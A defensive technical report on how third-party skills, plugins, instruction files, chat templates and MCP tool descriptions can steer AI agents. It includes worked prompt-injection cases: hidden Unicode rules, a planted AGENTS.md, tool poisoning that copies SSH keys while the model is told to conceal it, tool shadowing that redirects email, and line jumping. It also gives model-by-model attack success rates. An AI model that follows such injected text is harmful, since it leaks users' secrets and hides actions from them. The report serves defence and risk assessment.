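# Third-party prompts, skills and tool descriptions as a supply-chain risk for AI agents

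## How AI agents come to run instructions written by strangers

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads some text, chooses an action such as opening a file or sending an email, gets the result back as more text, and repeats this until the task is done. A program around the model, called the client, performs the actions using the files, accounts and network access of whoever runs the agent. Much of the text that steers an agent comes from third parties rather than the user or the company that trained the model. People share prompts and workflow templates, and they publish skills, which are folders of instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts, and plugins, which bundle skills with other components. They also run tools for agents to call, each with a written description from which the model learns what the tool does and when to call it. In this report, an *item*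 is any of these that an agent takes from another party.

Most programs contain code that somebody else wrote, which engineers call the software supply chain, and an attacker who corrupts that code reaches everyone who uses it. For AI agents, the supply chain also includes plain-language instructions in prompts, skills and tool descriptions. Whoever writes these instructions, or changes them later, can influence what an agent does with another person's permissions.

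Strangers already supply agents with many skills and tools. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counted 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors in the whole of ClawHub, the largest public registry of skills, in March 2026. A wider count cited in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) found 238,180 unique skills across three distribution platforms and GitHub by the same month. Agents usually get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects an agent's client to servers offering tools, data and prompts. In July 2026 the MCP project put downloads of its main developer kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but that figure includes automated rebuilds, so it is a poor measure of how many people use them.

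Suppose an analyst has to send out a sales report every Monday. On a public marketplace she finds a plugin called "weekly report", by a developer she has never heard of, and adds it to the agent on her work laptop. The plugin contains one skill, which explains how to write the report, and the settings for one MCP server. The server has two tools, one that queries the company's sales data and one that emails a summary. This is an ordinary plugin. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026), which introduced the new plugin format on Google's behalf, uses almost the same example, a package that queries a reporting database and writes the team's weekly summary.

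### What the model reads

The *context* is all the text a model reads before it produces its next step. On Monday morning, the context of the analyst's agent begins with a system prompt containing her company's standing rules. It also includes descriptions of the available tools, the names and short descriptions of the installed skills, and the analyst's request. As the agent works, the client adds the full text of any skill the agent opens and the result of every tool call.

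Anthropic's *Define tools*, a documentation page for developers who use the Claude models, shows the template that joins some of these parts. Anthropic's interface builds a single system prompt from an opening line about tools, formatting rules, the tool definitions, the developer's own system prompt and some tool settings, in that order. A stranger's tool description therefore appears in the system prompt before the developer's own instructions. In the sample that OpenAI publishes for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, the tool descriptions are in the developer's message, directly below the developer's instructions. Markers separate one message from the next, but they don't separate the instructions from the tool descriptions, because both are in the same message.

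The position matters because developers train models to rank text by its role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a ranking in which system prompts outrank user messages, and models should treat tool results as information, not instructions. A tool description starts with more authority than a web page the agent fetches.

The ranking is not strictly enforced, however. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing language models with databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the contents of the field separately so that the database never executes them as a command. A language model has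 no such separate channel. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. *Prompt injection* is text that exploits this to make a model follow instructions its user or operator did not intend. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever be able to prevent it completely.

Ye and colleagues examined how models internally represent the boundary between roles. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for different roles and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then tested text whose style didn't match its marker. In three of the models, the classifiers gave text that sounded like a user but was marked as tool output a 79% to 88%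 probability of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the classifiers showed the least role confusion to 70% when they showed the most.

Ye and colleagues tested attacks on models from 2025, and most of the models ignored plainly worded injections nearly every time, so training clearly helps. They suspect that training mostly teaches models to recognise familiar attacks. If so, attacks with new wording would still work.

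An attacker can do harm more easily through an installed item than through a web page, because an agent must mistake the page's text for an instruction, whereas a skill already is one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, count the missing boundary between data and instructions among the format's most serious weaknesses, because a skill file consists entirely of instructions. Even a model that could tell the two apart perfectly would therefore still follow a malicious skill, since it is meant to follow skills.

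### How a tool enters the context

In MCP, the agent application is the *host*, and it starts one connector, or client, for each server. (Outside MCP, "client" usually means the whole application, as it does in this report.) Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification of 28 July, makes the host responsible for gathering context from all servers and enforcing consent. An application may first query a server for the protocol versions and features it supports, but this is now optional; earlier versions of the specification required an opening handshake.

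The analyst's application then requests a list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the server returns a name, a prose description and an input schema for each tool, and that each input in the schema can have its own description. The application places these definitions in the context. When the analyst asks for her report, the model picks the query tool and writes the arguments. The application sends the call, the server runs the query, and the result enters the context as text. The same steps repeat for the email.

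The specification restricts the length and characters of a tool's name but sets no comparable limit on its description. Developers have good reason to write long descriptions, because Anthropic calls detail in them by far the most important factor in how well a model uses tools and recommends at least three or four sentences for each. In an attack known as tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in this text, which models learn to pay attention to. The specification requires clients to distrust a server's annotations, which are optional notes on a tool's behaviour, unless they trust the server. But clients cannot discard the description in the same way, because the model needs it to know when to call the tool.

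MCP is designed to let the model choose which tools to call. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any call and that applications show which tools they expose, but implementers don't have to follow either recommendation. The list of tools can also change, so the model may later read a different list from the one the analyst saw when she installed the plugin. A server can notify subscribed clients of changes, and each list now has a cache lifetime, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

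The host also puts all the servers' descriptions before the same model, even though a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into another server. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project concluded that risk therefore belongs to the session as a whole rather than to any single server. An agent that reads private data, takes in untrusted text and can send messages out is vulnerable to data theft, whichever servers supply those capabilities. The weekly-report plugin gives an agent all three.

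### How a skill loads

A skill enters the agent's context more gradually. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which introduced the format, describes "progressive disclosure", a scheme that keeps the context short. At startup, the agent loads only each skill's name and description into the system prompt, whether or not anyone ever uses the skill. These take about 100 tokens per skill, according to the Agent Skills *Specification*. When a request seems to match a skill, the model opens the skill's main file, SKILL.md, and its full text joins the context. The recommended size is under 5,000 tokens, or several pages of prose. SKILL.md can point to other files, which the model opens if they seem necessary.

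The agent can run a script without reading it, which Anthropic presents as an advantage. In its example, a script extracts the form fields from a PDF without either the script or the PDF entering the context. The model may therefore have no information about what the code does except the description in SKILL.md and the script's output. According to Li, Guo and colleagues, the client usually runs the command on the user's machine with the user's privileges, captures the output and inserts it into the conversation.

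Written instructions can also lead an agent to run code. Some skills include a setup script, which clients do not run automatically, but a model that reads an installation command in SKILL.md may issue it as a tool call. Li, Guo and colleagues searched ClawHub for risky installation commands, such as downloading a program and running it immediately, and found 6.6 to 22.8 times as many in SKILL.md files as in setup scripts. The ratio depends on how much of each file they searched, and their study concerned careless authors more than hostile ones, but someone who inspects only a skill's code will miss most of these commands.

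### What a plugin package contains

Until recently every client had its own way of packing skills and servers together. Agent Plugins 1.0, published on 6 August 2026 by a committee from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, with Google joining the same day, gives them a common one. A plugin is a folder. In the new format the analyst's would look like this:

```
weekly-report/
├── plugin.json
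├── skills/
│   └── weekly-report/
│       ├── SKILL.md
│       └── scripts/
└── mcp.json
```

The file plugin.json is the plugin's *manifest*, which names the package. The Agent Plugins specification requires only two fields in it, an identifier for the format's version and a name. The plugin's own version number, author and source repository are optional, and clients must not reject a plugin merely because the author's email address is not a recognisable address. The format also has no support for signatures, so it gives clients no way to verify the author field.

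The other file, mcp.json, lists the servers. For a local server, it gives a command that the client runs on the user's machine. File paths in the package must stay inside the plugin's folder, but according to the specification this does not sandbox the running process. The client also determines whether the process inherits the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. For a remote server, the file contains little beyond a web address. A machine controlled by the publisher sends the tool descriptions later, when the client requests the list. If the weekly-report server is remote, the analyst can read every file in the folder without seeing the two tool descriptions her agent will act on.

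Hou and colleagues acknowledge that version 1.0 has no installation mechanism, distribution protocol, permission model, sandboxing requirement or check on provenance (verifiable information about who made an item, from what source and how). They justify the omissions by arguing that a code editor and a managed company platform have different responsibilities to their users. Kirschner (2026), one of the format's maintainers, likewise leaves approval and trust to publishers, provenance systems and each client's own policy in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*. This division of labour is sensible for a format meant for many products, but it means that people installing plugins can infer nothing about safety from the words "compatible with Agent Plugins".

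Clients fill the gap differently. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* describes settings that let a company block particular plugins or restrict its staff to approved marketplaces. The same products also read a folder reserved for them, which may contain custom agents, commands, rules and hooks (actions that a client triggers automatically at set moments). Other clients ignore that folder, so a package tested in one product may behave differently in another.

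Adoption of the plugin format is still partial. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting it at launch. However, Apache Magpie, an open-source project that distributes skills, ships two kinds of manifest because no single one works in every client.

### The parties

Six parties have a hand in what the analyst's agent does on Monday.

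| Party | What it controls | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The wording of the item and any code in it | A developer the analyst does not know |
| Publisher | The release of new versions and, for a remote server, the machine behind the tools | The same developer, or whoever takes over the account |
| Registry | Which items people can find, and what checks come first | The public marketplace |
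| Installer | Whether to add the item, and whose permissions the agent then uses | The analyst |
| Operator of the agent | The system prompt, the client's settings and what the agent can reach | The company's IT department |
| Model developer | How the model ranks one piece of text against another | The laboratory that trained the model |

One person can fill several of these roles, and on a private computer the installer and the operator are usually the same. The author and the publisher are listed separately because an account can change hands. The analyst may have judged the developer's work correctly and still receive the next version from somebody else.

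### How an item differs from a software package

Much of this resembles package registries such as npm for JavaScript. People reuse, update and build on items in both, and some of the same problems recur. Of the skills whose dependencies Li, Guo and colleagues could resolve, 49.6% relied on a package version with a publicly known vulnerability. In 78.3% of those cases, the vulnerability was already public when the author released the skill, whereas npm packages mostly become vulnerable after release. Skill authors generally publish without the lock files and automated checks that keep bad versions out of mature registries. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) adds that a skill has no formal interface contract and no statement of its side effects or of the conditions that must hold before it runs.

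Harm caused by prose alone has no real precedent. Of the 48,682 skills on ClawHub, 27,102 contain no executable code. A conventional malware scanner would find nothing in them to analyse, yet each can direct an agent that has a shell and an email account. Skills also differ from ordinary packages in who calls them. A developer writes and reviews the calls into an ordinary package, while an agent selects the skill itself and composes the command from the user's request and whatever else it has read.

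Borrowed permissions, by contrast, are an old problem, since an npm package can also run with the rights of the person who installs it. With agents, the borrowed permissions are broader. According to *Beyond Maliciousness*, a user installs a skill by copying a folder to where the agent looks for it, and the skill then acts within the agent's session, with the shell, files, network access and credentials the agent already has. This can make the agent a *confused deputy*, a program that another party tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. For example, the weekly-report skill can get into the sales database without a password of its own if its instructions persuade an agent that has one.

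ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier design that OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, gave outside developers much less control over the agent. Each plugin had a manifest that fixed its permitted operations, kept all its code on the provider's servers, and had to be reviewed before release. Li, Wu and colleagues attribute the low uptake of plugins partly to the programming skill they required and their inability to express multi-step procedures. Skills removed both obstacles by using plain-language instructions, but they also dropped the fixed list of permitted operations.

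How much a skill can reach now depends on the client. The same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's API but can run with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, its coding agent, though Claude Code has since added isolation modes. A skill may list tools to be approved in advance, but the format does not require it to declare everything it will use, so operators cannot tell from the declaration whether a given sandbox is restrictive enough.

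## Listing the third-party instructions an agent loads

The weekly-report plugin is only one way that text written by strangers reaches the analyst's agent. The agent may also read an instruction file in the folder where she starts it, a prompt she copied from a public library, or a web page that a skill refers to. An inventory lists all of these for one agent in one working folder, because the same program reads different files when she starts it in another folder.

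### Taking the inventory

1. List every agent in use, the account it runs under and the folders where people start it. Include workflow platforms and any models that run locally.
2. Search those folders, and each client's own configuration folder, for instruction files, skills, plugins, hooks and MCP settings. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a toolkit for authorised security teams, maps the files that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI keep on a machine.
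3. Connect to each MCP server and save what it returns, including the descriptions inside the input schemas and any ready-made prompts.
4. Open each item and note the scripts, commands, packages, servers and web addresses it refers to. Then open those, and continue until nothing new turns up.
5. Run an ordinary task and, if the client allows it, save the full request it sends to the model. Any text in the request that is missing from the list came through a channel the search overlooked.

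Connecting to an unfamiliar server carries some risk. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), cites a flaw that let a malicious server run commands on a machine that connected to it through mcp-remote, a widely used connection program. This step is best done on an isolated machine without real credentials.

For every entry, the inventory should say who writes the text, when it loads, whether a person sees it, whether it can change without the installer doing anything, and whose permissions it acts with. These are the usual answers:

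| Channel | Who writes it | When it loads | Does a person see it? | Can it change unasked? | Whose permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt library | Anyone who publishes there | When someone runs the prompt | The wording, but often not the settings | Yes, if a program fetches the latest version; a copy stays fixed | Those of whoever runs it |
| Workflow template | The template's author | At import, then at every run | Only by opening each step | A copy stays fixed, but pages it fetches do not | The accounts the importer connects |
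| Community node | The package's author | When the workflow runs | The name and the form, rarely the code | With an update | The whole workflow platform's |
| MCP tool description | Whoever runs or packages the server | When the client requests the tool list | Rarely in full | Yes, if the server is remote | The agent's |
| MCP server prompt | Whoever runs or packages the server | Usually when the user picks it | The name, sometimes the text | Yes, if the server is remote | The agent's |
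| Skill | The skill's author | Name and description at startup, the rest on use | Only by opening the folder | With an update | The agent's |
| Project instruction file | Anyone who can write to the folder | When the agent starts there | Rarely, and some text may be invisible | Yes | The agent's |
| Plugin manifest | The plugin's author | At installation or startup | Usually the plugin's name | With an update | None of its own |
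| Plugin hook | The plugin's author | At set moments, such as the start of a session | Rarely | With an update | The user's, often with no model involved |
| Chat template in a model file | Whoever packaged the model | At every call to the model | Almost never | Only with a new download | The agent's, and sometimes those of the program running the model |
| Web page an item refers to | Whoever controls the address now | During the task | Rarely | Yes | The agent's |

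Even companies that monitor their agents often don't see the tool descriptions those agents load. Shen and colleagues note that MCP does not validate a description's wording and that most monitoring systems never display it.

### Shared prompts and workflow templates

A copied prompt can be less safe than it looks, because prompt libraries often share settings along with the text. LangSmith, a service from the company LangChain for developing and monitoring language-model applications, has a public library called Prompt Hub where people exchange prompts and whole agents. The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw in Prompt Hub, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that the security company Noma Security had found and named AgentSmith. An attacker could publish an agent whose settings sent its traffic through the attacker's proxy, an intermediate server. Anyone who adopted and ran the agent could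 then expose their API keys and prompts to that server. Reading the prompt would not have revealed the problem, because the harmful part was in the settings.

LangChain responded within eight days by adding a warning for anyone copying an agent with a custom proxy, according to BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data*. The company said the flaw affected only people who chose to use malicious public prompts, a small part of its user base. That limits the damage, but public libraries exist so that people can use each other's prompts. The inventory should therefore record the model address and other settings that come with a shared prompt.

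Workflow templates also contain more than text. On n8n, a platform for automating tasks across services, a template is a file that describes a series of steps, some of which may be AI agents. *I built an n8n workflow that audits other n8n workflows*, a post on n8n's forum, describes free templates with access keys written into them and agents that can send things out without a person's approval. The author thinks most of these templates were made with good intentions, but importing one means accepting a stranger's decisions about what an agent may do alone.

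Some steps need a community node, an npm package that adds a new kind of step to n8n. *n8mare on auth street* (Raj and Plate, 2026) analyses a malicious node that posed as a Google Ads integration. Once installed, it appeared in the workflow editor beside the official nodes and displayed an ordinary form for the user's Google Ads credentials. n8n encrypted the credentials and stored them properly. When the workflow ran, n8n decrypted them and passed them to the node, as it does for every node, and the node sent them to the attacker's server.

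Community nodes are not isolated from n8n and have the same access as n8n itself. The malicious package had 3,498 weekly downloads, but Raj and Plate do not know how many n8n servers install community nodes, so the number of victims is unclear. Organisations that run their own n8n server can turn community nodes off with a single setting (The Hacker News, 2026). Those that keep them should list the nodes inside every imported workflow as separate entries.

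### Instruction files in a project

Coding agents look for instruction files in the folder where they start. The most common is AGENTS.md, which explains where code lives, which commands to run and what to check before finishing a change. It is ordinary Markdown with no required sections or fixed schema, as Kearns (2026) explains in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* for the Agentic AI Foundation. A program therefore cannot detect a bad file by looking for unexpected fields.

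Editors such as Cursor have their own version, called rules files, which developers share in public collections. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, showed that a rules file can contain instructions no reviewer can see. Some Unicode characters do not appear on screen, but models still read them. Karliner's team at Pillar Security used these characters to hide instructions in a harmless-looking rules file, then asked Cursor for a simple web page. The page loaded a script from an attacker's site, and Cursor's reply to the developer did not mention the script. The post's list of references contains a harmless example, a request in invisible characters for the model reading it to print emoji and add a joke about getting hacked.

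This was a demonstration by a security company, and Karliner reports no victims. But the hidden characters were also invisible to reviewers approving changes on GitHub, so a poisoned file could pass an ordinary review and affect everyone on the project. It could also survive in copies of the project. Cursor and GitHub both replied that users were responsible for checking. GitHub has since added a website warning for files that contain hidden Unicode text.

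An attacker can plant instructions for an agent outside a shared project. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an attack on a customer's computer in which a coding agent followed an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The file was written to look like engineering notes, and it led the agent to try to install function-color, a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security's software stopped the installation.

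A web page can save a file to Downloads without a click and set the file's name and contents. Operating systems block a downloaded program until the user approves it, but a text file doesn't trigger this protection. Forever Security built a page that planted an AGENTS.md file this way. When the company tested the attacker's original text in an isolated virtual machine, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fetched and ran the malicious package. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that the company also reproduced the attack on Claude Code, which since September 2026 has read AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md file, Claude Code's own format.

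The experiment shows that a website could plant such a file, but nobody knows how this one reached the customer's computer. Forever Security also says that about half its customers run an agent in Downloads. KIberblick cautions that the company sells monitoring for agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. Either way, Marc David (2026) gives sound advice in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, which is never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder you do not control. The inventory should therefore record who can write to each working folder as well as who wrote the files now in it.

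### Chat templates in model files

People who download a model and run it themselves also have to check its chat template, which joins the messages in a conversation into one text and adds markers to separate the roles before the model reads it. The template often comes with the model, and in GGUF, a common format for models that run on personal computers, it can be stored inside the model file. Whoever packages the file can change the template. Many people download a repackaged copy rather than the original developer's release, so the packager may be someone they don't know.

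A chat template is a small program, usually written in the Jinja language, that can include conditions. It could add a sentence to the system prompt only when a conversation concerns a certain subject. The user would not see the added sentence, because chat windows normally show messages as they were before the template processed them. The sentence would also have the highest rank in the conversation, because the template writes the markers that assign rank.

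In 2024, researchers disclosed a vulnerability (CVE-2024-34359) in llama-cpp-python, a popular library for running GGUF models. The library ran the templates in model files without a sandbox, so a malicious file could execute an attacker's code on the machine that loaded it. The maintainers fixed this by adding a sandbox, which restricts what a template can do to the machine but not what text it can give the model. An inventory of local models should therefore include each template's text and the name of whoever packaged the file.

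### Web pages that an item refers to

Skills and prompts often send an agent to online documentation. Many websites now publish an llms.txt file, which summarises the site for language models. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to large technology companies, defence contractors and Fortune 500 firms. The startup found 8,265 files, counting both llms.txt and a longer variant, and 120 of them pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered.

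The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server whenever a machine ran them. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Each package also recorded which programs had started its installation, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent.

The companies' documentation was genuine, and an attacker would have needed only to claim an unused name. An inventory that records a page's address but not the packages and domains the page mentions would miss this risk. *What is actually inside llms.txt*, an analysis of several hundred thousand llms.txt files, found that 2.54% came from parked domains and advertised those domains to agents, and that a small share contained instructions aimed at the model reading them.

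### How one item loads another

Installing an item means accepting everything it later loads. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) describes a typical chain, in which a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script contacts an MCP server. The user approves the plugin but not the individual steps. Later steps are also harder to inspect. Anyone can read the skill and a programmer can read the script, but the server's owner can change its responses without changing any file in the package.

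Hooks can start a chain before the user has typed anything. The documentation of *anywhere agents*, a package of shared settings for coding agents, describes a harmless example. At the start of every Claude Code session, a hook runs a setup script that updates the shared AGENTS.md file, skills and settings. This is convenient for a team, but it means that Monday's inventory may be wrong on Tuesday even though nobody has installed anything. (An attacker can use the same kind of hook to stay on a machine.)

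An item can also load text that its author didn't write. Red Hat recounts a flaw that Pluto Security found in Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace for Claude Code. Hookify read rule files from the project folder and passed their contents to the model through a channel reserved for hooks, which the model trusted. Anyone who could add a file to a project could steer the agent of any Hookify user who opened it. Pluto Security worded five attacks as ordinary project conventions and tried them on Claude Opus 4.6. All five made the model leak environment variables and secrets, and the model flagged none as injections. Anthropic closed the report as intended behaviour, since users confirm that they trust a folder before the agent works in it. But a user who clicks "trust" probably doesn't know which plugins will read the folder or how much authority they will give its contents.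 The inventory therefore needs entries for both Hookify and the rule files.

SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* summarises a demonstration in which a plugin offered a skill for managing software libraries. When a developer asked the agent to install a common Python library, the skill redirected the installation to an attacker's altered copy. The copy worked as expected, and the skill remained active in later sessions.

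Automated checks can also miss nested components. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-cj9h-qx8g-pq2g* (2026) describes a flaw in how n8n checked whether people were allowed to use the credentials in a workflow. The check covered credentials attached directly to each step but not those in a workflow written inside a step. Someone with permission to edit a shared workflow could use the inner workflow to reach credentials they weren't allowed to use.

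A chain in the inventory is complete when it ends in either a fixed file that the installer has a copy of or something another party controls, such as a remote server. In the second case, the inventory should name that party.

### What an AI bill of materials records

Many organisations already keep a software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Two standards for these lists now cover AI. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI systems and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. An AI bill of materials in these formats can identify a model and record its supplier, licence, training data, intended use, known limitations and cryptographic hashes of its files. CycloneDX can also list outside services and their addresses, so it can include a remote MCP server.

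These versions have no dedicated entry for a prompt, a skill or a tool description. Someone can add a SKILL.md by hand as a file with a hash, but the programs that generate the lists mostly look for software packages, so they could easily miss a text-only skill.

A bill of materials also describes what somebody shipped, but an agent loads much of its context only when it runs. It would not list the tool descriptions that a remote server sends today, or the AGENTS.md in the working folder. A model file's hash changes if somebody alters the chat template inside it, but nobody can tell from the hash what the new template does. The formats also do not record which of the user's permissions an agent will use when it follows an item. An organisation that already keeps a bill of materials can use it for models and packages, and link it to the inventory, which covers the rest.

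### The inventory for the weekly-report plugin

Suppose the analyst's plugin uses a remote server. Its skill includes a script that draws charts with a public Python package, and SKILL.md tells the agent to consult a style guide on the developer's website. Her inventory would look like this:

| Entry | Who writes it | When it loads | Could she read it before installing? | Can it change without a plugin update? | Whose permissions? |
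|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plugin.json | The developer | At installation | Yes | No | None of its own |
| Skill's name and description | The developer | Every session | Yes | No | The agent's |
| Text of SKILL.md | The developer | When she asks for a report | Yes | No | The agent's |
| Chart script | The developer | When the agent runs it | Yes | No | Her account on the laptop |
| Charting package | The package's maintainers | When the script runs | Yes, but not in the plugin's folder | Yes, unless the script fixes the version | Her account on the laptop |
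| mcp.json | The developer | When the client starts | Yes | No | None of its own |
| Description of the query tool | Whoever runs the server | When the client requests the tool list | No | Yes | The agent's, including access to sales data |
| Description of the email tool | Whoever runs the server | When the client requests the tool list | No | Yes | The agent's, including the ability to send email |
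| Style guide | Whoever controls the website | When the agent fetches it | Yes, as it was that day | Yes | The agent's |

Her company uses a hosted model, whose provider supplies the chat template, so she has no entry for that channel. She should add any AGENTS.md file in the folder where she starts the agent. She should also find out whether customers can type into the sales records, because the agent reads those records and a customer's comment could contain an injection.

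Four of the nine entries can change without a plugin update, and none of those four is in the folder she downloaded. She can save the current text of the two tool descriptions and the style guide, and note the charting package's version, so she can check later whether any of them has changed.

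## Judging what a poisoned tool description can do

The analyst installed her plugin without seeing its two tool descriptions. If their author is hostile, the most damage an attack could do depends on what her agent can already access, and its chance of success depends largely on which model she uses.

### How a description can leak private files

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gave tool poisoning its name. The security company built an MCP server with a single tool, which added two numbers, and connected it to the Cursor editor. Besides the numbers, the tool had a third input, a text field called "sidenote". The attack worked like this:

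1. Cursor requested the server's list of tools and put the description in the model's context.
2. The user asked for a sum. According to the description, the tool would work only if the model first read two files and copied them into the sidenote. One contained Cursor's MCP settings, which often include credentials for other servers. The other was the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers.
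3. The model read both files and prepared a call containing the two numbers and the stolen text.
4. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed little more than the tool's name. Even the expanded view left out the key.
5. Once the user approved, Cursor sent everything to the server, and the tool returned the sum.

The researchers had also instructed the model, in the description, not to mention the files and to explain the mathematics of addition instead. The user got a correct answer with a short explanation and had no reason to suspect anything.

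Cursor asked for permission, but the approval step failed because the dialog left out the part of the call that mattered. According to Invariant Labs, the same attack works on any client that neither checks tool descriptions nor shows them properly.

### How a description can redirect a trusted tool

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server had a tool for sending email, and a malicious one had another tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false technical notice that the email tool had to send all messages to a certain address to avoid a routing problem, and that using the real recipient's address would crash the application and lose data. When the user asked Cursor to email a particular person, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address.

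This attack is called tool shadowing. The email server worked as its owner intended, and the only trace of the attack was the recipient's address in the tool call. If the analyst installed a currency converter from another developer, its description could redirect her Monday sales summary in the same way, even if she was right to trust the weekly-report plugin.

### Why the agent need not call the poisoned tool

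*Jumping the line*, by the security company Trail of Bits, explains why such attacks get past MCP's main safeguards. The client loads every tool description when it connects to a server, before the user has approved any call. The company named this "line jumping" because the attacker's text arrives before the checks.

In a tool description, Trail of Bits researchers claimed that the user's computer ran an unusual operating system on which every command needed a prefix. The prefix was a command that let anyone with an account on the machine read and change the user's files. The description also listed ordinary questions, such as how much disk space was left, that the model should answer using the prefix but without calling the tool. The clients and models they tested, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when using other tools.

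MCP is supposed to ensure that a tool can do harm only when someone calls it, and that one server cannot interfere with another. Line jumping defeats both protections, because the model reads the malicious text and then acts on it through trusted tools. Even a server the analyst never uses is therefore a risk while it is connected. A person reviewing the tool calls may not help much. Many coding tools let users approve commands automatically, and people often ask an assistant about subjects they don't know well, so they may not recognise a harmful addition to a command.

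### Four attacks compared

Tool shadowing is one form of tool poisoning. An attacker can also write a description that merely makes a tool look like the best choice, or put instructions in the data that a tool returns. A defence against one of these attacks may not stop another.

| Attack | Where the attacker writes | Must the agent call the attacker's tool? | Example for the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
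| Tool poisoning | A tool's description or other metadata | No | A description makes the agent copy a private file into a query |
| Tool shadowing | The description of one tool, about another | No | A currency converter's description changes who receives the sales report |
| Selection manipulation | A tool's name, description and input schema | Yes | A rival sales-query tool gets her queries and the data in them |
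| Injection through tool results | The data a tool returns | No, if a trusted tool returns the attacker's text | A customer's comment in the sales records contains instructions |

Researchers use "tool poisoning" to mean different things. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of 25 attack types, uses it for fabricated validation results that get past security checks. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) uses it for tools that look harmless but do damage when the agent runs them. Comparing success rates therefore requires checking what each study counted.

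### Results on models from 2025

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement in *MCPTox*, using 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers. In each test they added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine ones, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tool it called and with what inputs. An attack succeeded if the model used a genuine tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

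The results list 20 "agents" because the researchers tested four of the 16 models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. On average, 36.5% of attacks succeeded. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Models almost never recognised the attacks. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, refused in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the instruction.

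Attacks that changed one input of a call the user had asked for, such as an email's recipient, succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the agent do something unrelated whenever it handled a certain kind of request succeeded 26.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed input is harder for a model to detect because the call still matches the user's request. The analyst's plugin is exposed to this kind of attack because its purpose is to send email.

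The researchers also found that an effective description needs a condition that triggers the action, the action itself and a plausible reason for it. They took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark for injection through tool results, and put them into tool descriptions. These succeeded 0.1% of the time on Qwen3-8b, an open-weight model from Alibaba, compared with 41.8% for the attacks written for MCPTox. An instruction in a tool result is the latest thing the model has read, but one in a description is part of a long list, and nothing prompts the model to act on it without a trigger.

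Wang and colleagues recorded the models' calls but did not check whether the calls did any damage. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports tests in which the coding assistant Cline carried out its calls in a sandbox. Across three kinds of attack, including running commands and leaking sensitive information, GPT-4o followed the poisoned description in at least 98% of runs and completed the user's request in at least 99%. A user who checked only whether the task was done would not notice the attack.

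### Results on models from 2026

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran the most thorough test so far, reported in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They used 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups, which made 9,720 combinations. The set-ups were 11 frameworks (libraries for building agents) and OpenAI's plain interface. Each agent had working tools for reading files and making web requests, and a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers' server recorded anything sent to it.

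Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the average hides enormous differences between models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
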